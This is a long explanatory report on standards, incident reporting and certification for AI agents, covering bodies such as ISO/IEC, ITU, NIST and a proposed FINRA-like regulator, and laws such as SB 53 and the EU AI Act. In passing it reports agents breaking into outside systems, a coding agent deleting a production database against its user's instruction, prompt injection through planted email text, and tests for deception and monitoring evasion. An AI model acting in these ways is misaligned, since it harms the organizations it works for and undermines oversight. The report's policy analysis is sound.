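# International standards for AI agents: transparency, incident reporting and certification

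## AI agents, and how standards, incident reports and certificates work

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and taking actions without instruction at each step. A person might ask one to fix a fault in a company's website or reconcile a month of invoices. Agents work on real computers, accounts and money, so their errors have direct effects. Governments and standards bodies have started to ask whether the methods that keep aircraft, medical devices and electrical goods reasonably safe could work for agents too. These long-established methods are agreed specifications, public documentation, compulsory incident reports and independent certification. An international regime would connect them across countries, so that Brazil would accept a test done in Singapore, and operators in Poland would learn when the same agent failed in Canada.

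### What an agent is made of

An AI agent is built around a model, today nearly always a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. The model cannot open a file or send an email by itself, so the developer (the organization that builds the model or the agent) connects it to ordinary software that can. This software gives the model tools, such as a web browser, a database or an email account, and a memory of stored notes that lasts from one session to the next. Sometimes it also gives the model sub-agents, which are further agents that take on part of the job. The deployer, the organization that uses the agent in its own work or service, sets the agent's permissions, which define the tools, data and accounts it may use and the actions it may take.

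Suppose an accounts clerk at a wholesaler types an instruction to chase every invoice more than 60 days overdue. A typical agent would go about it like this:

1. The software sends the model the clerk's instruction, a list of the available tools and any relevant notes from memory, for instance that one customer, a hospital, always pays at the end of the quarter.
2. The model produces a short, structured request to search the company's ledger for unpaid invoices older than 60 days.
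3. The software checks this request against the agent's permissions, runs the search, and adds the result (eleven invoices, each from a different customer) to the text that the model receives next.
4. The model's next request starts a sub-agent, which reads the past correspondence with the eleven customers and returns a summary. Two of them dispute their bills.
5. Leaving out those two and the hospital, the model drafts eight reminders. If the permissions cover sending, the software sends them. If not, it stops and waits for the clerk's approval.
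6. The software stores a note that the reminders went out, and the clerk gets a summary.

A chatbot given the same instruction would only write a polite reminder letter. The clerk would still have to search the ledger, read the correspondence and send the letter, and might well notice a wrong figure along the way. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 widely used agents, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) write that chatbots often cause harm when a person acts on their output, while agents can cause it directly.

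Errors can enter at any of the six steps. The ledger may be out of date, or an old customer email may contain planted text that the model treats as an instruction, an attack called prompt injection. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), which gathers the views of 23 experts on agent security, points out that a failure in an older AI system may come down to a single input and output, whereas an agent's failure unfolds over a whole sequence of reasoning, tool use and memory. Explaining an agent's failure afterwards therefore requires knowing that sequence.

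The line between chatbot and agent is blurry. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compares the use of Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and office work, with that of ChatGPT. In one week of June 2026, 60.3 percent of exchanges in Codex used at least one outside tool, as did 21.9 percent of those in ChatGPT. The researchers acknowledge that tool use is an imperfect measure, since a chatbot may look something up during an ordinary conversation.

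Definitions vary accordingly. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries whose definition of an AI system underlies the one in EU law, reviewed the vocabulary in *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026). A companion post, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, describes AI agents as systems that perceive and act on their environment with some autonomy, using tools when needed to reach specific goals. It reserves the term "agentic AI" for systems of several coordinated agents that work over longer periods with little supervision. The invoice agent is a borderline case because it has one sub-agent.

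Staufer and colleagues needed a definition they could apply to each product, so they set four conditions. An agent must work with little oversight. It must pursue a high-level goal, which in practice means making at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions. It must be able to change things on a computer and select its own tools. It must also adapt to new tasks. This last condition suits a survey of general-purpose products better than a safety rule, because an agent that only paid bills would fail it but could still empty a bank account.

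### From a law to a certificate

Most industries whose products can kill people follow the same sequence. Legislators set a general aim, such as that a lift must not fall. Engineers, usually in a committee with manufacturers and regulators, write a standard, an agreed specification that turns the aim into measurable requirements. Following the standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. A laboratory then tests the product.

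Conformity assessment is any procedure that checks whether a product, process or organization meets a standard or a legal rule. In its least strict form, the manufacturer checks its own work and signs a declaration. Certification is stricter and requires an independent body to state in writing that the product, process or organization meets the standard. In accreditation, another body, often a national one, examines and approves the laboratories and certifiers themselves.

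After the sale, users and manufacturers report incidents, investigators work out the causes, and the committee revises the standard. For AI, an incident is an event in which a system caused harm or broke the limits set for it, though legal definitions differ and the OECD's covers only events with actual harm. A near miss is an event that could foreseeably have become an incident but did not. If the invoice agent emails a hospital a threat of legal action and the wholesaler loses the account, that is an incident, but it is a near miss if the clerk catches the email in the approval queue.

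The Boeing 787's battery went through every step of the chain, which failed at first but later worked. US law requires airliners to be airworthy, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) turns that requirement into detailed rules. Those rules were not written with large lithium-ion batteries in mind, so in 2007 the FAA wrote special conditions for the 787, requiring the design to prevent any self-sustaining rise in temperature. Boeing and its suppliers ran tests, including one that drove a nail into a battery cell, and Boeing estimated that a cell would give off smoke less than once in ten million flight hours. The FAA certified the aircraft in August 2011.

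In January 2013 a battery caught fire in a parked Boeing 787 in Boston. Nine days later another began to smoke in flight over Japan and forced an emergency landing. By then the whole fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours. The FAA grounded the 787 in the United States, and regulators elsewhere did the same. Boeing put the battery in a steel box that vents outside the aircraft, and flights resumed that spring. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not regulate, concluded that Boeing had not designed for the worst effects of a short circuit inside a cell and that the FAA had failed to notice. In 2017 RTCA, a nonprofit that writes aviation standards, issued a tougher battery standard with a test that forces cells to overheat and checks that the battery contains the damage.

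Aviation is unusual in that a government authority certifies the aircraft itself. Accredited private certifiers work further down the supply chain, where they check factories against AS9100, the industry's quality standard. AS9100 is a management-system standard, which means it covers how an organization runs its processes but not how its product behaves, so a factory can hold a valid certificate and still make a bad part.

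### What disclosure, certification and reporting each contribute

Transparency lets outsiders see what a developer claims about an agent. They have nothing definite to check until the developer publishes what the agent can do, how it was limited and how it performed in tests. Developers publish little of this. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information on each of 30 agents, 240 entries in all, and found nothing public for 135 of the entries. Only four of the agents had safety evaluations of the agent itself. Even a number that a developer publishes with confidence can be wrong, as Boeing's estimate was.

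Certification has an independent party check a developer's claim before the product reaches the public, which neither disclosure nor an incident report can do. But a certifier can only examine the conditions that somebody thought to test. The Boeing 787, for example, was certified with a fault that testing had missed.

Incident reports reveal conditions that nobody anticipated. This matters more for agents than for batteries because an agent assembles tools, data and sub-agents as it runs. Pustozerova and colleagues observe that the circumstances behind an incident may therefore never have existed during development or testing. The fault may also lie in how components interact, even when each one works as designed. However, reports come late, often after someone has been harmed, and they depend on people being willing to file them. Pustozerova and colleagues cite EU aviation law as evidence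 that people can be required to report incidents and still be treated fairly when they do. The law combines mandatory and voluntary reporting, requires identifying details to be removed, and protects people who report honest mistakes from punishment.

### Why the matter became urgent in 2026

In 2026, AI agents entered computer systems without authorization. In July, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic's models entered several outside systems during security tests. Use of agents grew steeply in the same months. In early June, OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported more than 5 million weekly Codex users, about a fifth of them office workers rather than programmers. By late July, Codex and a newer agent, ChatGPT Work, together had 10 million users, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's agents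 hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026). By the end of September, they had over 35 million, according to IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026), a Chinese account of OpenAI's developer day. That is only about 3 percent of the 1.2 billion people who use OpenAI's products each week, according to the company's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026).

Large businesses are adopting AI agents first. McKinsey's survey of 1,719 people, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), found that 40 percent of respondents from organizations with over $1 billion in revenue were scaling up agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. At smaller organizations the share stayed at 22 percent. KPMG's US survey for the third quarter (KPMG, 2026) found that 62 percent of organizations were building, testing or deploying agents, and that 25 percent had multi-agent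 systems in service, up from 6 percent in the previous two quarters. Consultancies' surveys probably overstate adoption. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), using nationally representative US Census Bureau data, found that only 18 percent of firms used AI of any kind in a business function between November 2025 and January 2026.

Head counts also don't measure how much work people delegate to agents. Johnston and colleagues found that, over the first half of 2026, the share of individual Codex users who submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. More than a tenth of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week, and people working this way are not reading every step.

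Very little of the chain of standards, incident reports and certificates exists for agents yet. NIST, the US standards agency, opened its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) in February, and aims for voluntary guidelines and industry-led standards. Arnaud Taddei chairs the security standards group at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN telecommunications agency. In ITU's *Why standards are key to agentic AI security and digital IDs*, Taddei said of the coming wave of agents: "We have absolutely no model to secure that in an interoperable manner." Taddei compared the work ahead to the layered model engineers drew up four decades ago for communication networks. Pustozerova and colleagues, writing in September, found no standard for reporting security incidents involving agents.

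### Where agents strain the chain

Copying the aviation system would not be enough, because agents differ from aircraft in ways that matter at nearly every link.

AI agents change after release, so a certificate may no longer describe an agent accurately by the time a buyer reads it. An aircraft certificate covers a particular design, and the manufacturer needs approval for any significant alteration. But a developer can replace the model inside an agent overnight, a deployer can connect a new tool in an afternoon, and the agent's own memory grows with use. People's uses for an agent can change too. Codex started in April 2025 as a command-line tool for programmers, and a little over a year later people were using it to draft contracts and analyze data. At its September event, OpenAI introduced agents that take on ongoing responsibilities, which gives their memory and surroundings more time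 to change after testing.

AI agents also act across borders, often several in one task. Aircraft do too, but under a 1944 treaty each is registered in a single country, and other countries recognize its airworthiness certificate if it meets the common minimum. Agents have no such arrangement. Nearly all of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined depend on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, all from American companies. If the wholesaler in the invoice example is Portuguese and one of its customers is Moroccan, a single bad email involves three legal systems, and possibly a fourth if the computers are in another country. Pustozerova and colleagues describe an agent that must confirm another system's compliance with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, before passing on personal data. They say that how to do this, legally or technically, is still an open question.

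An agent's behavior depends on its permissions, and this may be the hardest difference to fit into a certificate. With read-only access to the ledger, the invoice agent can at worst produce a misleading list. With access to the email account it can insult customers, and with access to the bank account it can lose money. The developer may not know which of these a deployer has granted, so Pustozerova and colleagues want incident reports to separate the autonomy and tools an agent had by design from those it actually used. They also want reports to record whether the agent acted under a person's login or its own identity. They compare agents to Android apps, which often request more permissions than they use.

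Deployers also change their minds about permissions. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on surveys of companies that deploy autonomous agents. In July, 75 percent of these companies let agents make some changes to live systems with only automated checks, or planned to within a year. In August, the figure was 56 percent. A one-month change in a trade survey is weak evidence of a trend, but a company that withdraws this permission changes what its agent can do to a live system, even if the developer has not changed the code.

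## Choosing who writes the standards

In late 2026, at least six organizations are each working on some part of the standards for AI agents, and no organization has the sole right to write them. They differ in who may join, how they approve a draft, how long that takes and whether anyone has to follow the result.

| Body | Who takes part | How it decides | Usual time to a standard | Legal force |
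|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the joint AI committee of two worldwide standards organizations | National standards bodies, about 40 as full participants | One vote per country | About three years | Voluntary, though trade rules favor its use |
| ITU, the UN telecommunications agency | 194 governments, plus companies and universities | Mostly consensus, with governments having the last word | One to four years | Voluntary unless a country writes it into law |
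| CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies | National standards bodies of 34 countries | Votes weighted by country size | Three years or so | Can give a presumption of conformity with EU law |
| NIST, the US standards agency | Its own staff, with public comment | The agency decides | Months to two years | Voluntary, though contracts often cite it |
| IETF, which writes the internet's technical protocols | Any individual | "Rough consensus," without formal votes | Often two years or more | Voluntary |
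| Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects | Anyone may contribute code; companies pay for board seats | Project maintainers and boards | Weeks to months | Voluntary |

### What each body can offer

SC 42 has the best claim to write a worldwide standard. Its parent organizations, ISO and IEC, are non-governmental organizations in Geneva that work together on information technology, according to the think tank CEPA. World Trade Organization rules also support this claim, because governments that regulate a product are supposed to start from the relevant international standard if one exists.

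Each country in SC 42 has one vote, so Luxembourg's counts as much as China's. But most of the influence lies in the drafting. Volunteer experts write the drafts in working groups, and their employers pay for their time and travel. A large technology company can keep several people on a draft for years. A poorer country's standards body may have nobody to send, and by the time it votes, the main choices are already in the text.

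The ITU does better on this point, since nearly every government belongs to it. On July 9, 2026, it launched a focus group on trustworthy AI agents at its AI for Good summit in Geneva. According to *UN's digital agency launches an initiative to make AI agents trustworthy* (Constantin, 2026), the group will develop frameworks for agents that people can recognize as agents, trust to stay within limits and hold accountable. The ITU worries that agents can impersonate people and make decisions nobody authorized. A focus group gathers experts before any formal standard exists and cannot issue one itself. It passes its work to a permanent study group, whose members draft and approve the text, so a standard that a laboratory could test against is probably years away.

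Wide membership also has a drawback. Governments in Africa and Asia often adopt ITU standards as policy because they lack the money to write their own, which makes the ITU attractive to any state or company with a finished draft. In 2019, for example, ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were proposing ITU standards for facial recognition. Membership is much less useful to a country that has no engineers to send.

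Standards from CEN and CENELEC can give legal protection to the companies that follow them. In request M/613, which updated one from 2023, the European Commission asked the two bodies for standards to support the EU's AI Act in ten areas, including risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and cybersecurity. They published the first in July 2026. It sets out how suppliers of high-risk AI should run and record their quality controls. According to CEPA, once the Commission formally recognizes the standard, any company that follows it will be presumed to meet the matching legal duties. None of the ten areas is specific to agents.

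The protocol groups are the fastest. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect a model to tools and data, in November 2024. Within about a year OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had adopted it, and in December 2025 Anthropic handed it to a new foundation under the Linux Foundation. The IETF is slower and more open. It has no members, and a working group chair may judge agreement by asking the people in the room to hum. Both groups include the engineers who build the systems, but a protocol defines how an agent passes a request to a tool, not whether the agent should have made the request.

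### Three years from proposal to standard

Suppose Canada's standards body wants an ISO/IEC standard for stopping an agent in the middle of a task. In the invoice example, the clerk might press "stop" after the fifth of eight reminders has gone out. The standard would have to settle how quickly the agent must halt, whether its sub-agent must halt too, and what the clerk must be able to see about the five emails already sent. The proposal would go through these stages:

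1. Proposal, about three months. Canada submits an outline and the countries in SC 42 vote over 12 weeks. Two-thirds of those voting must approve, and at least five must name an expert to work on it.
2. Drafting, about a year. A working group writes the text, mostly in video calls.
3. Committee draft, four to eight months. National bodies get at least eight weeks to comment, and often a second round. One country may want sub-agents left out, and another may want a maximum stopping time in seconds.
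4. Enquiry, six months or more. After time for translation, every ISO and IEC member may vote over 12 weeks. The draft passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating countries approve and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.
5. Final approval and publication, three to six months. If the text has changed technically, members vote once more, yes or no, over eight weeks.

With time to answer comments, the total comes to about three years. The committee then reviews the standard every five years.

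Model developers move faster than standards committees. Google announced Gemini 3.5 Pro in May 2026 and released Gemini 3.6 Flash on July 21, with 3.5 Pro still unreleased (Kahn, 2026, *A FINRA for AI?*). At two months per release, a developer would bring out 18 models while Canada's proposal went through the committee. ChatGPT appeared while SC 42 was still writing ISO/IEC 42001, its management-system standard for AI, which it published a year later, in December 2023.

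Europe's record is no better. The Commission's first request, in 2023, set a deadline of April 2025, so the July 2026 standard came about 15 months late. The EU has postponed some of the AI Act's most demanding duties for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, partly because companies had no standards to follow. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC agreed to publish delayed drafts as soon as they pass the enquiry vote, which saves months but removes a round of scrutiny.

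Slowness matters less for rules that don't depend on which model an agent uses, such as a rule that a person must be able to stop an agent and its sub-agents together. It matters more for a list of attacks that an agent must resist, which could be out of date before the enquiry vote. To move faster, committees can publish a technical specification, a provisional kind of standard that skips the enquiry stage. ISO and IEC can also put a finished outside document directly to a vote. The Linux Foundation's SPDX, a format for listing the components of a piece of software, became ISO/IEC 5962 that way in 2021, after programmers had used it for years. Engineers could likewise write and test an agent protocol quickly, and countries could vote on it once it works.

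### Standards that already bear on agents

Several existing documents cover part of what an agent standard would need, though their authors wrote most of them with other systems in mind.

| Document | Status | What it offers for agents |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Published 2022 | Vocabulary. It defines an AI agent as an automated entity that senses its environment, responds and acts toward goals, which is broad enough to take in a robot vacuum cleaner |
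| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | Technical specification, published 2024 | Controllability: how a person or another system can observe an automated AI system, intervene and take over |
| ISO/IEC 42105 | Still a draft in 2025 | Guidance on human oversight of AI systems |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Still a draft in 2025 | Logging of events in AI systems |
| ISO/IEC 42001 and 42006 | Published 2023 and 2025 | How an organization manages AI, and how auditors certify that it does |
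| European quality-management standard | Published July 2026 | Quality controls for providers of high-risk AI under EU law |
| Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent | In use, Linux Foundation | How agents connect to tools and to one another |

TS 8200 comes closest to Canada's proposal. It treats the handover of control as a process that takes time and can go wrong, which fits an agent halfway through a batch of emails. It does not cover an agent that has passed part of its task to other agents, possibly run by another company.

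The larger gaps arise because agents differ from earlier products. None of these documents specifies how a deployer should limit an agent's permissions according to the damage it could do, when a new tool or a larger memory invalidates an old test result, or how to test several agents that work together. There is also no standard for incident reports, as Pustozerova and colleagues pointed out.

### NIST's initiative and the center behind it

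Among the six bodies' programs, only NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative, announced on February 17, 2026, began with agents and covers several of these gaps at once. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* divides the work into three parts. NIST will help industry develop agent standards and promote US leadership in the international bodies. It will support open-source protocols, with National Science Foundation funding for their security. It will also do its own research on agent security and identity, including, according to NIST, security evaluations that buyers could use to compare agents.

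The agency moves quickly for this field, but it cannot compel anyone. It asked for comments on agent security by March 9 and on a paper about agent identity by April 2, and it planned meetings starting in April on what holds back adoption in particular industries.

Foreign governments may wonder whose interests the initiative serves, since the announcement inviting them to a common standard also gives "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier" as an aim. NIST's history with encryption supports both trust and suspicion. In 2000 it chose a Belgian design as the US encryption standard after an open international contest, and that standard is now used worldwide. A few years later it endorsed a random number generator promoted by the National Security Agency, then withdrew it after leaked documents in 2013 strengthened suspicions of a backdoor. The contest earned trust because outsiders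 could attack every candidate in public, and NIST could use the same procedure for agent standards, whatever the initiative's stated aim.

The center at NIST that leads the initiative has been renamed twice. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the US Department of Commerce renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complaining that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". It became CAISSI between late July 2026, when Kahn still used the old name, and October 12, when Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) used the new one. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives the center the same role as in 2025, as industry's main contact in the government for testing, but refers to "SI systems" instead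 of the 2025 announcement's "AI systems". The second renaming therefore seems to have changed the center's emphasis more than its mandate.

The center's staff changes matter more than its name changes. One director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, and the administration had already replaced its first choice, Colin Burns, because he had once worked at Anthropic. In October Reuters relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House. By November 8, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), staff were reporting to the White House, and the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, though NIST is taking comments until February 22, 2027, on the center's draft about measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)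 reported that a House committee advanced a bill in June to put the center into law. That would make the center harder to abolish, but not necessarily more independent.

### An industry-funded body modeled on FINRA

On July 14, 2026, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a new standards body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates stockbrokers in the United States. FINRA is a nonprofit funded by the brokers (Deutscher, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body*), and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it. FINRA writes rules, inspects firms and can fine or expel them.

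*A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, by Hassabis, proposes a body that would test the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biological weapons. Tests for agents could look for attempts to get around safety guardrails and for signs of deception. Any model that scored above certain thresholds on benchmarks chosen by the body would count as "frontier," regardless of its country of origin or whether its developer released it openly. The tests would change perhaps every quarter. The body would at first design them with the developers, and later keep some secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

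Most of the body's money would come from industry, because large-scale testing needs expensive computers and people whom AI companies also want to hire. Independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers would sit on the board. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the US market. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers, and overall it would have far more power than any organization in the table above.

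Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, quickly endorsed the idea, as did David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, who usually opposes tech regulation. Claims Journal carried a Bloomberg report, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), that the Trump administration was considering something similar. The SEC would supervise it. Kahn explains that no other federal agency has explicit legal authority to delegate powers to a self-regulator.

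Critics answered that a regulator paid by an industry tends to go easy on it, and some evidence from FINRA supports them. Brad Bennett, its former enforcement chief, has said that its fines are so low that some large brokers find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk brokers "restricted" but labeled none in the first year, while the consultancy SLCG found at least 13 that seemed to qualify. SLCG advises firms that litigate over securities, so it has some interest in finding fault, but it is still hard to defend labeling none.

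*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) compares the plan to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took their fees from the companies whose debt they rated. It notes that FINRA guards against this by giving members of the public more board seats than industry. That safeguard is weak because FINRA can ask to remove it. Four months after the paper, FINRA asked the SEC for permission to give industry the majority (*FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules*, Bureaucracy Times, 2026).

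Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us*, concludes that self-regulators can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. Nguyen and colleagues think the design can be repaired. Under their proposal, industry would pay for shared testing equipment but contribute nothing to the group that defines "safe," and independent institutions would run the evaluations. Each company would commit both money and access to its models, including unreleased ones, in a single multi-year agreement, so that it could not quietly withdraw either. This is better than adding outsiders to the board, because it keeps industry money out of the decision where it could do the most harm. However, Nguyen and colleagues do not say who would provide the neutral funding.

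A harder problem for agent standards is that the proposal covers only models, and a test before release cannot assess the permissions a deployer grants later. Models below the frontier threshold would be exempt, yet the invoice agent could run well on a cheap one. A frontier body could find out whether a model tends to evade its limits, but someone else would have to write the rules for the system around the model.

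### Making the choice international

Hassabis hoped that the American body would become the starting point for shared international standards. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic broadly agree, and all three want the United States to set the terms for a body with international reach, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* asks why foreign companies would submit to US approval, and finds that the only reason offered is access to the American market.

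That reason may be enough for companies that sell there. Kahn points to drug regulators in many countries, which rely heavily on the US Food and Drug Administration when deciding whether a drug is safe. But the FDA earned that position over decades, and a new body with industry funding would not start with the same credibility. Market access would also have no influence over a model that a government built for its own military. Nguyen and colleagues expect the EU, the UK, South Korea and Japan to hesitate as well, and propose reserving seats for allied governments from the start.

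Poorer countries would gain little from that remedy, because most of them are not among the allies it is meant for. China has called for a global AI organization open to all countries, and in July President Xi Jinping offered developing nations Chinese AI technology and training. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes China's ambition to build alternative institutions for governing AI. An American body that leaves out most of the world therefore risks producing two sets of standards, even though agents from each side would still work in the other's systems.

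By October Hassabis, who had given up the daily running of Google DeepMind and become its chair, wanted something broader. He told a summit in Dublin on October 14 that an international body should set standards for developing and using AI safely. Aristegui Noticias' *Google DeepMind pide estándares internacionales para el desarrollo y uso seguro* (2026) reports that he called the recent break-ins by AI agents early warnings, and said serious incidents could follow within one or two years. He wanted certification to be "dynamic," in proportion to the risks and quick to adapt. Such a body would need members, money and a voting rule before it could certify anything, and negotiating those could easily take longer than the two years in his warning.

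Dividing the work among existing bodies would probably be quicker. For Canada's stop rule, engineers at the Linux Foundation or the IETF could agree within months on the signal that halts an agent and its sub-agents. NIST could publish a test for the signal and invite outsiders to break it. SC 42 could then vote on a specification that companies already use, and CEN and CENELEC could adapt it to give it force in EU law. The ITU could bring in governments that SC 42 seldom hears from, if someone pays for their experts to join before drafting ends. The plan depends heavily on NIST for the test, and therefore on a center whose staff now report to the White House.

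## Deciding which agents are covered and how strictly

A rule for stopping agents would be close to useless if it missed the ones that could do the most damage, but applying it to every spam filter would be wasteful. Existing laws classify AI by the computing power used to train a model, the developer's revenue or the area of use. Other proposals would classify it by what a model can do in tests, or by the finished agent's autonomy and permissions.

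The choice matters because one model can do very different jobs. Suppose the wholesaler from the invoice example uses the same model in three agents. The first drafts reminders for the clerk to send, and the second sends them itself. The third administers the production database, the live system that holds every order and payment, and can change or delete any record in it. In July 2025, a coding agent with similar access, from the company Replit, deleted a user's production database after the user had told it to change nothing. Yet most current laws would treat the wholesaler's three agents almost identically.

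### Training compute and revenue

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, classifies a model as "frontier" if its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, exceeds 10^26. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would need about 29 days to perform that many. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) as well as the original run, according to the law's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

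Any developer that trains such a model must publish a basic report on it. Heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer," one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Legislators raised that figure from $100 million in response to objections, and an analysis by the California State Assembly describes the result as "very light-touch." New York's RAISE Act uses the same two criteria, and Illinois's SB 315 also singles out large frontier developers. All three laws center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank.

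Legislators like these tests because a developer can estimate compute before training starts, and revenue appears in its accounts. SB 53 requires a yearly review of its definitions, with the first due by January 1, 2027. The review must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A compute test does well on the first two criteria but badly on the third, since only the developer knows the true figure.

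The revenue test exempts small companies, including some that could do a lot of harm. A startup with $40 million in revenue could run database agents for thousands of businesses using another company's model and have no obligations under SB 53. The legislature acknowledged in the act that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks. In November 2026, a state report recommended baseline standards for all AI companies, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The recommendation is not yet law.

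A worse problem is that compute no longer tracks capability well. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates had typically been too high. Kaplan attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification cited by backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, so it is comparable with California's count. A reply to the post points out that Anthropic's largest models may still exceed 10^26 operations.

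Anthropic would remain a large frontier developer as long as it had trained one model with more than 10^26 operations. But SB 53 requires a pre-release report for each frontier model, so a newer, more capable model below that threshold would not need one. California could lower the threshold, but better algorithms would eventually let developers train capable models below the new one too. backslashN's larger worry is that several proposed international agreements depend on monitoring big computing clusters, so they would miss a developer who reached dangerous capabilities on a smaller one.

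A lower compute threshold also covers more harmless models. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that a broad definition of "frontier" would impose unnecessary regulation on relatively benign models. This is a fair objection to using compute alone, but it doesn't apply to regulating a cheap model that somebody has connected to a bank account.

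### How agents fit the EU's categories

The EU's AI Act regulates models and the systems built on them separately. A general-purpose model is classed as posing "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, or if the European Commission designates it. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as lifts, or if it serves a listed purpose in one of eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems but kept the categories.

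The Act does not define "agent", as Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agents Under EU Law*. An agent still meets every part of the Act's definition of an AI system, which allows for "varying levels of autonomy" and for adapting after release. The model inside the agent is a separate legal object, so the American company that built the wholesaler's model has one set of duties, the company that built the agent has another, and the wholesaler, as deployer, may have a third.

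How strict those duties are depends mainly on what the agent is used for. Nannini and colleagues sort agents into nine common types and list the rules that apply to each. An agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk, while one that processes invoices is high-risk only if it also assesses creditworthiness. An agent that writes and deploys code usually faces only transparency duties under the Act, though the draft European cybersecurity standard identifies open-ended code execution as a risk.

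This makes sense for a law meant to protect people's rights, since an unfair ranking can deprive someone of a job even if the agent cannot send an email. But the database agent could destroy a company's records and still not count as high-risk, because the Act has no category for agents with general power to act on computers.

An agent can also change category when its code stays the same. If the wholesaler let its invoice agent decide which individual customers may buy on credit, the agent would become high-risk. The wholesaler could then take on the duties of a provider because it had changed the system's purpose.

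Gradual change is harder to handle. The Act treats a "substantial modification" as grounds for a new assessment, but an agent's behavior may drift as its memory grows, without any single modification that qualifies. As of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents whose drift nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. They advise providers to start with a full inventory of the agent's external actions, the systems and data it touches, and the people it affects. Any classification by permissions would need the same inventory.

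### Measured capability

Hassabis's proposed body would use benchmark scores, which can measure an ability such as hacking directly, whereas compute is only an indirect sign of it. The difficulty is choosing which benchmarks to use.

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but saw drawbacks in using it as a limit. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss, Radar Digital reports, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 but scored much lower, 137 against 149. The index results come from varying test configurations, so small gaps mean little. Kaplan also warned that a limit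 on pretraining alone could push developers toward heavier reinforcement learning, which has its own safety risks. Anthropic would rather combine tests of finished models' capabilities, tests of whether they can escape monitoring, and measures of how much AI contributes to building new AI.

A capability test also comes late for deciding which agents to cover, because the developer learns the result only after paying to train the model. Like any test of the model alone, it doesn't account for the permissions that a deployer grants later.

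### Tiers based on autonomy and permissions

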